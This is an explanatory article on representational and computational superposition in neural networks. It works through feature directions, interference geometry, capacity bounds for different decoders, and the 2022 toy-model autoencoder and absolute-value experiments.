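# Representational and computational superposition in neural networks

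## Features, directions and interference

In neural networks, superposition means that a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature is a property of the input, such as "this sentence is in French" or "there is a curve at this spot", and a layer's dimensions are the numbers that make up its internal state. Superposition matters most to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to recover the algorithm a trained network runs from the numbers inside it. Because a layer in superposition represents more features than it has numbers, researchers cannot get a full list of those features by matching each number to one recognisable property.

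In representational superposition, a layer stores more sparse features than it has dimensions, where "sparse" means that only a few features are active on any one input. In computational superposition (or "computation in superposition"), a nonlinear layer computes more new features than it has neurons. Both depend on the same geometry, which a reader can check by hand in two dimensions.

### Neurons and activation vectors

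A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. The state of one layer is a list of d numbers, the activation vector a, which can be pictured as a point in d-dimensional space. In many layers, each number is the output of a neuron. A neuron multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds the results and a constant (its bias), and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum. Nearly all work on superposition uses the ReLU function, ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

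The ReLU's bend at zero lets a layer compute functions that weighted sums cannot. For example, if x and y are each 0 or 1, the neuron ReLU(x + y − 1) outputs 1 when both are 1 and 0 otherwise, so it computes their AND. No function of the form ux + vy + c can do this, because its values at (0,0) and (1,1) always add up to the same total as its values at (0,1) and (1,0), whereas for AND the totals are 1 and 0. A network with only weighted sums can't compute AND, however many layers it has.

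Some activation vectors do not come from neurons. One example is a word embedding, the vector that a language model looks up for a word. Rotating all the embeddings and undoing the rotation in the weights that follow would leave the network's behavior unchanged, so the individual coordinates are not special. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) reserves the word "neuron" for coordinates where something like a ReLU breaks this symmetry.

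### Features as directions

"Feature" has no universally accepted definition. Elhage and colleagues considered counting any function of the input as a feature, but this is too broad because it includes mixtures such as "cat plus car". Restricting the word to properties that humans understand is too narrow, because a network that predicts how proteins fold may learn a chemical regularity that no chemist has named. They tentatively defined features as properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, and acknowledged that this is slightly circular. Toy models avoid the problem because the experimenter chooses the features. In a large trained network, any count of features depends on this unsettled definition.

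What researchers do mostly share is a picture of how features sit in a layer. Each feature k has a value f_k on a given input (a number, or just 0 or 1) and a fixed vector φ_k, its feature direction, which gets added to the activations in proportion to that value. With m features in all,

a = f_1 φ_1 + f_2 φ_2 + … + f_m φ_m, or a = Σ f_k φ_k for short.

The features themselves can be very complicated functions of the input. Only the last step, from feature values to activations, is linear.

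The hypothesis that a trained network's activations are sums of feature directions has decent but uneven support. The classic example is arithmetic on word embeddings, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is supposed to give "queen". Guha (2026), in *Representational Capacity*, repeated this with a language model's embeddings and found "queen" among the 40 nearest vectors, but not first. Some features also seem to need more than one direction. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) proposes that activations are still sums, but that each term can occupy a small subspace of several dimensions. Most theory of superposition still assumes single directions, as do the results that follow.

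The other standard assumption is that features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs. Most tokens in a text do not refer to Martin Luther King, and most positions in a photograph contain no dog's ear. Mathematical work sets a hard limit on how many features can be nonzero at once. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel et al., 2024) calls a set of features s-sparse if at most s of them are nonzero on any input, with s far smaller than both m and d.

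### Reading a feature back

To get a feature's value out of the activations, take the dot product of a with some vector r, plus a constant if one helps. This is the read-off. The reason for insisting on something so simple is that a neuron in the next layer begins by doing exactly this, a weighted sum plus a bias, so a feature with a good read-off is available to the next layer in one step. (How accurate a read-off has to be before the feature counts as represented is a matter of some dispute, and it affects the results a good deal.)

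The natural vector to try is the feature's own direction. If all directions have length 1, then

φ_j · a = f_j + Σ f_k (φ_j · φ_k), the sum running over all k other than j.

The first term is the correct value of feature j. The remaining terms are interference, the error that other active features add to the reading of feature j because their directions are not perpendicular to φ_j. If all the directions are perpendicular to each other, every dot product in the sum is zero and the reading is exact. But a d-dimensional space has at most d mutually perpendicular directions, so a layer with more features than dimensions must have some interference.

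The smallest interesting case has three features in a plane. The directions φ_1 = (1, 0), φ_2 = (−1/2, √3/2) and φ_3 = (−1/2, −√3/2) are 120° apart, so every pair has dot product −1/2. If each feature is either present or absent, there are four cases up to relabelling, with zero, one, two or three features present.

| Features on | Activation vector | Reading of 1 | Reading of 2 | Reading of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
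| none | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | −1/2 | −1/2 |
| 1 and 2 | (1/2, √3/2) | 1/2 | 1/2 | −1 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With one feature on, its reading is correct and the other two readings are −1/2 instead of 0. Applying a ReLU to each reading sets the negative values to zero and removes the error, a solution that small trained networks also learn. With two features on, their readings are each 1/2, which is too low but still positive. With all three on, the vectors cancel and the layer is in the same state as when no feature is on.

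*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) uses the same three vectors for red, green and blue, with values between 0 and 1. A dark red (one third red, no green or blue) and a salmon pink (full red, two thirds each of green and blue) both land on the point (1/3, 0). If no colour may use more than two of the three primaries, each point in the plane corresponds to a single colour again, but salmon and white are no longer allowed. Sparsity works in much the same way in larger networks. The layer can hold many features because it does not have to distinguish every combination of them.

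A different read-off can remove only part of the error. Taking two thirds of each dot product and adding 1/3 gives 1 for the active feature and 0 for the others whenever exactly one feature is on, but it gives 1/3 for all three when none is on. By Elhage and colleagues' formal test, a layer exhibits superposition if the matrix of all dot products φ_j · φ_k has no inverse. Here each row contains 1, −1/2 and −1/2 in some order and sums to zero, so the matrix has no inverse.

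### Why there is so much room

An interference of one half is severe, but no arrangement of three unit vectors in a plane has a smaller maximum. The Welch–Rankin bound, which Ivanitskiy and colleagues take from the theory of vector packings, implies that some pair among n unit vectors in d dimensions must have a dot product of size at least √((n − d) / (d(n − 1))). For n = 3 and d = 2, this minimum is exactly 1/2. As n grows far beyond d, it approaches 1/√d, which is only about 0.01 in a layer with 10,000 dimensions.

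Random directions in a high-dimensional space are usually nearly orthogonal. *High-Dimensional Vector Semantics* (2018) builds random unit vectors in d dimensions by setting each coordinate to +1/√d or −1/√d with equal chance. The dot product of two such vectors is a sum of d terms, each +1/d or −1/d with equal chance. These terms mostly cancel, so the dot product has an average of zero and a typical size of 1/√d. The chance that its size exceeds a tolerance ε is at most 2·exp(−dε²/2), so one can draw roughly exp(dε²/4) vectors before a pair over the limit becomes a concern. *Blessing of dimensionality* (2018) credits Kainen and Kůrková with discovering in 1993 that such exponentially large families exist.

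The exponential estimate is large only when d is large enough for the chosen ε. At d = 10,000 and ε = 0.1 it gives e^25, about 70 billion directions. At d = 1,000 and the same tolerance it gives e^2.5, about twelve, far fewer than the thousand exactly perpendicular directions available. The estimate is pessimistic for moderate sizes, since Guha found that optimised vectors pack far more tightly than the standard formula for random ones predicts. Even so, the number of features that fit is sensitive to ε, the amount of interference the layer's readout can tolerate.

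What that reader sees is the sum of many small overlaps. If k features are active, each adds an error of size about 1/√d with a random sign, and k random errors of that size add up to about √(k/d). Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Ball and the Box*, take this as their starting point. The total number of stored features, m, does not appear in it. With d = 10,000, a hundred active features give a typical error of 0.1, and 2,500 give 0.5, which is already halfway between "off" and "on". (With many readings to get right at once, m does come back in, through the worst error among them.)

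Guha measured the angles between token embeddings, the vectors for the word-pieces in a language model's vocabulary, across dozens of open models. Vocabularies typically have 30,000 to 130,000 entries and embeddings typically have 768 to 8,192 dimensions, so the vectors cannot all be perpendicular. In one group of models, mostly the wider ones, the cosines cluster tightly around zero. In another group the average cosine is well away from zero, typically between 0.1 and 0.9, and Guha concludes that those models do not use superposition in their embeddings. Random vectors of these widths are already nearly perpendicular, and Guha notes that training mostly preserves the initial arrangement. The near-zero cosines in the first group therefore show that there is room for many features, but they are weak evidence of how many the model represents.

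### Polysemantic neurons and compositional codes

Superposition is easy to confuse with polysemanticity, the observation that a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Superposition would explain polysemanticity, because when there are more features than neurons, the features cannot each have their own neuron. But neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. Suppose a layer has two neurons and two features, with directions (2, 1) and (1, 2). Both neurons respond to both features, so both are polysemantic. Yet the read-offs (2/3, −1/3) and (−1/3, 2/3) recover the two feature values exactly for every combination, so nothing is in superposition. The neurons are polysemantic only because the features do not line up with them.

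A count of polysemantic neurons is poor evidence of how crowded a layer is with features. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, cites 2024 work in which polysemantic neurons appeared even though the features did not outnumber the neurons. Another survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), reports that nobody has measured how much of the polysemanticity in a trained model comes from superposition rather than other causes.

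Superposition can also be confused with composition, in which a pattern of several features represents one thing. *Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) illustrates composition with an example from the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe, in which neurons that are either on or off represent coloured shapes. With four colours and four shapes, there are sixteen possible objects. A code could use one neuron for each object, or it could use four colour neurons and four shape neurons and represent a red triangle by switching on "red" and "triangle". The second code represents sixteen objects with eight neurons, but it is not superposition because its features are the colours and shapes, and there are only eight of them. It cannot distinguish a red triangle shown with a blue square from a blue triangle shown with a red square, because both pairs switch on the same four neurons.

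One could instead number the sixteen objects in binary, using four neurons and one pattern per object. The features are then the objects themselves, represented in four dimensions, and Olah describes this as maximal superposition. It works only if no two objects ever appear together, and most colours and shapes cannot be picked out by a single read-off. Olah's general point is that the two strategies trade off because they use the same space. A set of m on/off neurons has 2^m patterns, enough for m features that combine freely or for 2^m items that never combine. Sparse features, which combine a little, fall in between.

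Being able to read a property from a layer does not show that the layer has a feature for it. In the sixteen-neuron code, adding up the four neurons for red objects gives a perfect reading of "red", but Olah would not say that the code has a "red" feature.

### Passing features on and making them

Suppose 5,000 sparse features can be read with little error from a layer of 1,000 ReLU neurons. This could happen in at least two ways. The features may already have been readable one layer earlier, with the weights merely carrying them across. Or the earlier layer may have held only 200 yes/no features, from which the neurons computed 5,000 new ones, such as the ANDs of 5,000 of the 19,900 possible pairs. The activations might look much the same in both cases, and one cannot tell from the layer's output alone whether the features were already readable in the earlier layer.

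Elhage and colleagues studied storage and computation in superposition separately in 2022. They first trained networks to compress sparse features through a narrow layer and then recover them. Next, they trained a network to compute the absolute value of each input with too few neurons for the obvious method, and took its success to mean that networks can use superposition for more than storage. Hänni and colleagues named the storage case "representational" superposition, in which features are in superposition only as information passes through a bottleneck. In their account, earlier theory had dealt with this case, and they set out to build models in which superposition helps a layer compute.

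Computational superposition has been harder to define than representational superposition. Li and colleagues use the term whenever many separate decisions depend on one vector that holds more features than it has dimensions. In their model, however, each decision has its own output neuron, so judged by the number of neurons relative to new features, only the input is in superposition.

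## Storing more features than dimensions

To store features, a representation must let their values be recovered. Giving each feature its own direction doesn't ensure this, since even a plane has room for a million directions. Some definitions of superposition leave out recoverability. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (Liu, Issa and colleagues, 2026) defines a representation as being in superposition if it is a linear function of the features and has fewer dimensions than there are features. The three vectors at 120° satisfy this definition, although they give the same activations when all three features are on as when none are.

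*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* uses a stricter definition, in which every feature's direction must overlap with at least one other's and a single decoder must recover each feature with an R² of at least 1 − ε. (R² is the share of a feature's variance that the decoder accounts for, so 1 is perfect recovery and 0 is no better than always guessing the mean.) Two overlapping features in a layer of a thousand dimensions would pass this test, so the definition must also require more features than dimensions. A layer of d dimensions therefore holds m features in representational superposition if m is larger than d, the activations are the sum Σ f_k φ_k, and one decoder recovers all m values to a stated accuracy on a stated set of inputs.

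We still have to specify the type of decoder, the accuracy and the set of inputs. Bounds on storage that seem to conflict are often just based on different choices of these.

### The 2022 autoencoder

For their storage experiment, Elhage and colleagues used an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its own input. The model has two steps:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Here x is the list of m feature values, and W is a matrix with d rows and m columns. Column i of W is the feature direction φ_i, so h is the sum of these directions weighted by the feature values. The decoder takes the dot product of h with every feature direction, adds a bias b and applies a ReLU. For comparison, Elhage and colleagues also trained a linear model, which is the same network without the ReLU.

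The data are synthetic. Each x_i is zero with probability S and otherwise uniform between 0 and 1, so a feature is active with probability p = 1 − S. Training minimises Σ I_i (x_i − x′_i)², where the importance I_i weights the error on feature i. After training, the length of column i shows whether the model represents feature i (length near 1) or has dropped it (near 0). Projecting the other columns onto its direction shows whether it shares that direction with other features.

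In the smallest run, the model compresses five features of unequal importance into two dimensions. When the features are dense, it gives the two most important ones perpendicular directions and drops the other three. When they are sparse, it also stores some of the others, and the directions are no longer all perpendicular.

When a model has 5 dimensions for 20 features, each 0.7 times as important as the one before, the linear model always keeps the top five. The ReLU model does the same when features are dense, but it stores more features as sparsity grows. The less important features start sharing directions first, and the most important ones last. They first form antipodal pairs, in which two features take exactly opposite directions, and other arrangements appear as the model stores more. The results are essentially the same with 80 features in 20 dimensions, where each feature is 0.9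 times as important as the one before.

The shapes are easier to see when all features are equally important. Using 400 such features and 30 dimensions, Elhage and colleagues computed how many dimensions the model uses per feature it keeps. As sparsity increases, this number stays at 1 and then, over a wide range, at 1/2, where features are stored in antipodal pairs, instead of falling smoothly. Individual features cluster at further fractions: 3/4 for a tetrahedron (four features in three dimensions), 2/3 for a triangle, 2/5 for a pentagon in a plane and 3/8 for a twisted cube-like solid with eight corners. Elhage and colleagues suspect that some of this geometry is specific to the toy model. The basic results are better supported, since researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI each reproduced them, although Redwood found that the boundaries between dropping a feature, having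 it share dimensions and giving it its own dimension look quite different with other activation functions.

In the pentagon, a negative bias can remove interference between neighbouring features. Neighbouring directions are 72° apart and have a dot product of about 0.31, so when the columns have length 1 and there is no bias, a feature with value 1 produces an output of 0.31 for each of its two neighbours instead of 0. The ReLU doesn't remove this error because it is positive. If the squared length of each column is 1.45 and the bias is −0.45, the active feature's output is 1.45 − 0.45 = 1, and its neighbours' outputs are 0.31 × 1.45 − 0.45 = 0. However, these settings weaken smaller signals, so a feature with value 0.5 has an output of only about 0.28. As a compromise, trained models have a slightly negative bias and columns slightly longer than 1.

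### Two features in one dimension

A model can store two equally important, independent features in one dimension as an antipodal pair, with directions +1 and −1, so that h = x₁ − x₂. The decoder reads the first feature as ReLU(h) and the second as ReLU(−h).

If neither feature is active, both readings are correctly 0. If only the first is active, h = x₁ and the readings are x₁ and 0, which is again exact, and the same goes for the second. Errors occur only when both are active, which happens with probability p². Say x₁ is the larger. Then the decoder returns x₁ − x₂ for the first feature and 0 for the second, and it is wrong by x₂ both times. In general each reading misses by the smaller of the two values. The smaller of two independent uniform numbers has a mean square of 1/6, so the two errors together cost 1/3 on average, and the loss is

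p²/3.

The alternative is to keep one feature exactly and replace the other by its mean, p/2, which the model can do by setting a bias. The cost is the variance of the dropped feature. Its mean square is p/3 and its squared mean is p²/4, so the loss is

p/3 − p²/4.

Sharing wins when p²/3 < p/3 − p²/4, that is, when p < 4/7.

Sharing a dimension between two features gives a lower loss than dedicating it to one, even when each feature is active half the time. At p = 0.05, sharing gives a loss of 0.0008, while dedicating the dimension to one feature and dropping the other gives 0.016, about nineteen times as much. The relative advantage of sharing keeps growing as features become rarer, because the loss from dropping a feature shrinks roughly in proportion to p and the loss from sharing roughly in proportion to p².

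The exact threshold depends on the features and the weights. If the first feature has importance 1 and the second has importance I ≤ 1, the same arithmetic gives p < 4I/(2 + 5I), which is 0.16 for I = 0.1. For yes/no features, the loss is 2p² with a shared dimension and p(1 − p) with a dedicated one, so the threshold is 1/3. If the features are not independent, p² is replaced by the probability that both are active, so two features that never occur together can share a dimension with no loss. The 4/7 threshold also comes from comparing two fixed settings of the weights, and lengthening both antipodal weights slightly raises it to about 0.58.

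Elhage and colleagues checked this case by training ten models at each combination of the second feature's importance, varied from 0.1 to 10, and the density p, varied from 1 to 0.01. They then compared the results with the calculated losses. The diagrams of the trained and calculated results both have sharp boundaries, where the best weights jump from one arrangement to another.

Tom McGrath of DeepMind, in a comment that Elhage and colleagues published with the paper, found an exact solution to the model without the bias, including an arrangement they had missed. When sparsity is low and both features are important, both weights settle near 1/√2, and the decoder outputs the average, (x₁ + x₂)/2, for both features. The loss is p/3 − p²/4, the same as keeping one feature and guessing the mean of the other, but this arrangement needs no bias. So when the features are equally important, a bias-free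 model also has a crossover near p = 4/7, between averaging two features and sharing a dimension between them.

A linear model gains nothing from superposition. In the antipodal pair, the best linear estimate of either feature from h has an R² of exactly 1/2, however sparse the features are. Half of each feature's variance goes unexplained, which is the same total as when one feature is dropped. More generally, for m independent features of equal variance in d dimensions, the best linear decoder leaves at least m − d feature variances unexplained, and storing d features and dropping the rest achieves this minimum. With a ReLU, the R² for yes/no features in the antipodal pair is 1 − p/(1 − p), or about 0.99 when each is active 1% of the time.

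Sparsity, too, is only part of the explanation. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reviews a model by Scherlis and colleagues with a quadratic loss, in which features share dimensions at the optimum only if their kurtosis exceeds 3, the value for a normal distribution. Kurtosis measures how much of a distribution's spread comes from rare large values. Yes/no features exceed this threshold when they are active less than about 21% of the time or more than about 79%.

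The narrow layer h is linear. All the autoencoder's ReLUs are in the decoder, one for each feature, so the model with 80 features and 20 dimensions has 80 ReLUs. Each one reduces the interference in one feature's reading. The model therefore has fewer dimensions than features but not fewer nonlinearities, which are the limited resource when a layer has to compute.

### What different decoders can recover

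In the autoencoder, the decoder is fixed and training finds the directions. Theorists have instead asked how wide a layer must be for a given kind of decoder to work with the best possible directions.

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, separate two claims that earlier papers often treated as one. Linear representation means that the activations are a sum of feature directions, and linear accessibility means that a linear read-off recovers each feature. They show that linear accessibility requires many more dimensions than linear representation.

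Suppose that at most k of the m features are active, with values between −1 and 1. Each feature has an ε-linear representation if it has a read-off with error below ε on every such input. Nearly orthogonal directions are enough for this, because if no two directions have a dot product larger than ε/k, then k active features together add an error of at most ε to any reading. By the earlier estimate for random directions, this takes about 4k² ln(m)/ε² dimensions. For 100,000 features and ε = 1/2, that is about 1,700 dimensions with three features active and about 18,000 with ten. The same kind of estimate underlies the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, which shows that m points fit into roughly log m dimensions with little change in their distances.

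The number of dimensions needed grows only logarithmically with the number of features, m, so a layer can hold exponentially many. It grows with the square of the number of features active at once, k. Garg and colleagues prove that this square is nearly unavoidable, since any scheme with linear read-offs needs on the order of (k²/log k) · log(m/k) dimensions.

1. Write down the table whose entry (i, j) is the response of read-off i to feature j. Its diagonal entries are close to 1, and its rank (the number of independent rows) is at most d.
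2. By a theorem of Noga Alon, a table of low rank with 1s on the diagonal must have a sizeable entry somewhere off it. If d is too small, this applies to every large enough subset of the features, so each such subset contains a pair that interferes by more than ε/k.
3. A result from graph theory (Turán's theorem) turns this into a statement about one feature: some read-off responds by more than ε/k to at least 2k other features.
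4. At least k of those responses have the same sign. An input with exactly those k features active gives a reading that is wrong by more than ε.

The proof has to use the whole table because a feature's read-off need not point along the feature's direction. Garg and colleagues build an example in which all the feature directions are almost parallel. They start with nearly orthogonal vectors, add one large common vector to every feature direction, and add a different one, nearly orthogonal to the first, to every read-off. The readings stay accurate, though the construction requires longer vectors and a wider layer. A common component can therefore raise the average cosine without preventing accurate read-offs, which weakens Guha's inference that token embeddings lack superposition because their average cosines are high.

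This result is compatible with the autoencoder's, where linear decoding gained nothing, because they use different measures of error. Consider a feature that equals 1 on one input in a thousand and 0 otherwise, with a read-off that is typically off by 0.1. The mean squared error is 0.01, ten times the feature's variance, so the R² is about −9. Yet checking whether the read-off exceeds 0.5 gives the right answer every time. Squared error adds up the small mistakes on all the inputs where the feature is absent, and a ReLU with a negative bias removes most of those mistakes.

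The bias and the ReLU do not remove the k² requirement in the worst case. If a ReLU neuron is positive on exactly the inputs where a yes/no feature is on, a threshold on its weighted sum separates those inputs from the rest, so Garg and colleagues can apply the same lower bound.

Features are much easier to read correctly when the input is not chosen to be a worst case. Ivanitskiy and colleagues analysed the autoencoder's own decoder on yes/no features, requiring only that a feature's reading exceed a threshold exactly when the feature is on. In one example, 50 features share 25 dimensions, and every pair has a dot product of +1/7 or −1/7. With k features on, a feature that is off can read as high as k/7, and one that is on can read as low as 1 − (k − 1)/7. For k = 3, these limits are 3/7 and 5/7, so any threshold between them always works. For k = 4, both limits are 4/7, and no threshold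 works for every input. But they also give an input with six features on for which a threshold of 6/7 identifies the right six, because the positive and negative overlaps partly cancel.

The same gap appears at every size. For well-spread directions, Ivanitskiy and colleagues show that readings are correct for every input with up to about √d active features, and for nearly all random inputs with up to about d/log m. This difference is large in a wide layer, so much of the k² requirement comes from covering rare, unlucky combinations of features.

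A more powerful decoder can remove the square even in the worst case. Compressed sensing, the branch of mathematics that reconstructs sparse signals from few measurements, uses basis pursuit, which chooses the set of feature values with the smallest total absolute value among all those that would produce the observed activations. In the colour example from the previous section, the point (1/3, 0) could be dark red, with a total of 1/3, or salmon pink, with a total of 7/3, so basis pursuit chooses dark red. For suitable directions, including random ones with high probability, the method exactly recovers every input with at most k active features, using about k log(m/k) dimensions.

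| Decoder | Requirement | Dimensions for k active features out of m |
|---|---|---|
| One linear read-off per feature | Value within ε on every input | about k² log m |
| Read-off with bias and ReLU | On or off, correct on every yes/no input | about k² log m |
| Read-off with bias and ReLU | On or off, correct on nearly all random yes/no inputs | about k log m |
| Basis pursuit | Exact value on every input | about k log(m/k) |

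The table leaves out constants and, in its first two rows, a gap of about log k between the number of dimensions that suffices and the number Garg and colleagues prove necessary. Basis pursuit is the least realistic decoder for a network because it solves an optimisation problem for each input, while the next layer gets only one weighted sum and one nonlinearity per neuron. Elhage and colleagues therefore use compressed sensing only as an upper limit, since their decoder can't recover more than basis pursuit can from the same number of dimensions.

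The number of features, m, can grow exponentially with d only if the number active at once, k, stays fixed. If each feature is instead active with a fixed probability p, then k is about pm and grows with m. Elhage and colleagues put this into the compressed-sensing bound and find that d must be at least proportional to m · p · log(1/p), so the number of features can grow only in proportion to the number of dimensions. Leaving out the constant, that is about 22 features per dimension when each is active 1% of the time, and about 145 when each is active 0.1% of the time. Doubling the autoencoder's hidden dimensions likewise doubles the number of features it learns.

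## The absolute-value experiments of 2022

The storage autoencoder has ReLUs only in its decoder, so it cannot be used to test whether a few neurons can perform the computations of many. Elhage and colleagues first tried to test this by putting a ReLU on the narrow layer and keeping the task of copying the input. This control mostly failed, and the reason led them to choose the absolute value as the next task.

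### Copying through a ReLU

The control model is

h = ReLU(Wx)

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

with the same sparse inputs between 0 and 1 as before. Elhage and colleagues gave it ten features and five neurons, with each feature 0.75 times as important as the one before. Such small models are hard to train well, so they trained 1,000 for each setting and examined the one with the lowest loss.

The network seems to fit more features into its five neurons as the features become active less often. When each feature is active at least half the time, every neuron serves one feature. When features are active about 20% to 50% of the time, the three most important features keep their own neurons, and the other two neurons hold three more features. At 5% to 8%, the five neurons hold eight features, and no neuron serves only one. Below about 4%, each feature corresponds to a pair of neurons, and since five neurons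 form exactly ten pairs, all ten features fit. Marius Hobbhahn repeated the experiment and reported the same results.

But the model would do better without the ReLU on the hidden layer. In the case where two neurons hold three features, the features have weights (1, 1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1), all scaled to length 1. If the hidden layer were linear, switching on only the (1, −1) feature would give h = (0.71, −0.71). The readings for the three features, in that order, would be 0, 1 and −1, and the output ReLU would turn the −1 into 0, so the output would match the input exactly. With the hidden ReLU, h is (0.71, 0) and the readings are 1/2, 1/2 and −1/2. The active feature now reads at half strength, and the (1, 1) feature appears to be half on. Longer weights and a negative output bias can repair some of the damage.

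Training removes the hidden layer's nonlinearity when it can. If the hidden layer has a bias, training makes every bias positive, so that the neurons operate where a ReLU leaves its input unchanged. For example, if no weighted sum falls below −10, a bias of 10 makes every neuron output its weighted sum plus 10, and the output bias can subtract whatever the extra 10s add. The hidden layer is then linear, and the network is the storage autoencoder again. Removing the hidden bias doesn't prevent this once there are enough features, because the model can imitate a bias by averaging over many of them. Elhage and colleagues concluded that the model uses the ReLU only if "absolutely forced", and considered this a significant weakness of the setup.

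Neel Nanda, another interpretability researcher, independently made the same mistake. In *200 COP in MI Exploring Polysemanticity and Superposition*, part of a list of concrete open problems in mechanistic interpretability, he describes a copying model that learned a large positive hidden bias and a large negative output bias to cancel it. He explains that the features already exist in the input, so the model only has to compress them. ReLUs are useful for computing new features, but on a bottleneck they just create interference. A test of computation therefore needs a target that the network can't reach by making its hidden layer linear.

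### A target that needs the ReLU

The absolute value is such a target, and ReLU neurons can compute it very simply:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

For x = 0.4 the first neuron outputs 0.4 and the second 0, and for x = −0.4 it is the other way round. The new model is

h = ReLU(W₁x)

y′ = ReLU(W₂h + b)

and its target is y = |x|, taken separately for each feature. As before, each x_i is zero with probability S, but otherwise it is uniform between −1 and 1, since for positive inputs the absolute value would be another copying task. The loss is still the squared error weighted by importance. The input and output weights are now independent, whereas the copying models used the same matrix for both.

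This model can't compute absolute values without the ReLU in its hidden layer. If the hidden layer were linear, each output would be a single ReLU applied to a weighted sum plus a constant. As x_i goes from −1 to 1, such an output can't change direction, but |x_i| falls and then rises.

Elhage and colleagues first trained the model with three features and six neurons, enough for two neurons per feature. It learned the standard solution, in which each feature has one neuron for its positive side and one for its negative side, and the output adds the two. The weights are unique only up to rescaling, because multiplying a neuron's input weights by a positive number and dividing its output weights by the same number doesn't change the network's behavior. For their plots, the researchers scaled every neuron so that its largest input weight had size 1.

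### A hundred features and forty neurons

The larger run has 100 features and 40 neurons, and each feature is 0.8 times as important as the one before. The naive solution uses two neurons per feature, so it computes the absolute values of the 20 most important features and ignores the other 80. The ignored features account for only 0.8²⁰, or about 1.2%, of the total importance.

Elhage and colleagues trained models at seven densities. In the table below, the second and third columns can be calculated from the density with basic probability, and the last column describes what the researchers saw in the weights.

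| Density | Active features per input, on average | Inputs with two or more active | What the neurons do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | all | each serves one feature |
| 0.3 | 30 | nearly all | each serves one feature |
| 0.1 | 10 | nearly all | a few are slightly polysemantic |
| 0.03 | 3 | 80% | a small number serve many features of low importance |
| 0.01 | 1 | 26% | more of them do so |
| 0.003 | 0.3 | 4% | the polysemantic ones serve still more features each |
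| 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.5% | all are highly polysemantic |

When the inputs are dense, one can read feature values off individual neurons. As the features become rarer, more neurons serve several features each. This sharing starts while most inputs still have several active features, and it starts with the unimportant features, whose errors add little to the loss (the thirtieth feature has about a thousandth of the weight of the first). Neurons that serve the most important features tend to keep serving only one. At a density of 0.01, a single network contains both shared neurons and neurons that serve one feature.

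Many neurons in between have one primary feature with a large weight and one or more secondary features with small weights. If a neuron's input weight is 1 for feature A and 1/4 for feature B, then B alone can never raise its activation above 1/4. Anyone who looked only at the inputs that activate this neuron most strongly would find A in all of them and conclude that the neuron detects A, even though the weaker activations come from a mixture of features. Elhage and colleagues point out that researchers had seen the same pattern in language models, where many neurons look interpretable from their strongest activations but respond to other things at lower levels. They call the resemblance "only suggestive". A neuron can also have weak secondary responses for other reasons.

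### Asymmetric superposition

To find out how a shared neuron computes, Elhage and colleagues traced the weights of a model with only a little superposition. Most of its neurons compute the absolute value in the straightforward way. Among the rest, two pairs of neurons each form a pattern they call asymmetric superposition with inhibition.

One neuron can serve both the positive side of x₁ and the negative side of x₂. With input weights 1 and −1 and output weights 1 and 1, it computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and adds the result to both outputs. Alternatively, it can have input weights 2 and −1/2 and output weights with the reciprocal magnitudes, 1/2 and 2.

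| Input weights | Output weights | Outputs when only x₁ = 1 | Outputs when only x₂ = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| (2, −1/2) | (1/2, 2) | (1, 4) | (1/4, 1) |

The correct outputs are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Both choices of weights give the correct output for the active feature. With equal weights, the inactive feature has a false reading of 1 in each case. With unequal weights, x₁ produces a false reading of 4 in the second output, but x₂ produces one of only 1/4 in the first.

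The interference has moved but is still there. If the input weights are a and −b, and the output weights are 1/a and 1/b so that both inputs are read correctly, the two false readings are a/b and b/a. Their product is always 1, because the neuron passes on only one number, so no choice of weights makes both small.

A second neuron can remove the large error, for example by computing ReLU(x₁) with an output weight of −5 to the second output. When x₁ = 1, the second output receives 4 − 5 = −1, which its ReLU turns into 0. This works for any positive x₁, since 4x₁ − 5x₁ is always negative. When only x₂ is active, the second neuron outputs 0, so the network's outputs are still (1/4, 1). With equal weights, the network would need to inhibit both outputs, one when x₁ is on and the other when x₂ is on. The unequal weights put nearly all of the interference on the second output, so one inhibiting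 neuron is enough.

On its own, though, the pair saves no neurons. It computes one side of each of two features, which two dedicated neurons, ReLU(x₁) and ReLU(−x₂), would do without error. Sharing helps only if the inhibiting neuron also computes something else.

For example, suppose the first neuron has the unequal weights above and the second computes ReLU(x₁/4 + x₃). The second neuron's output weights are 1 to the third output, so that it handles the positive side of a third feature, and −16 to the second output.

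| Only active feature | First neuron | Second neuron | Output 1 | Output 2 before its ReLU | Output 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 1 | 2 | 1/4 | 1 | 4 − 4 = 0 | 1/4 |
| x₂ = −1 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/4 | 1 | 0 |
| x₃ = 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −16 | 1 |

Two neurons now handle three sides, and the only errors remaining after the output ReLU are two false readings of 1/4. The second neuron has a primary feature, x₃, and a weak secondary one, x₁, much like the neurons in the 100-feature run.

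This works for one active feature at a time, but it can fail badly for two. If x₁ = 1 and x₃ = −1, the second neuron's sum is negative, so it outputs zero and the false reading of 4 comes back. If x₂ = −1 and x₃ = 1, the second output receives 1 − 16 and x₂ is lost. Nanda distinguishes alternating interference, where one feature is on and the network has to avoid reading the other, from simultaneous interference, where both are on. When features are rare, alternating interference is far more common. In his account, the 2022 toy models mostly learn to handle alternating interference and fail on simultaneous interference.

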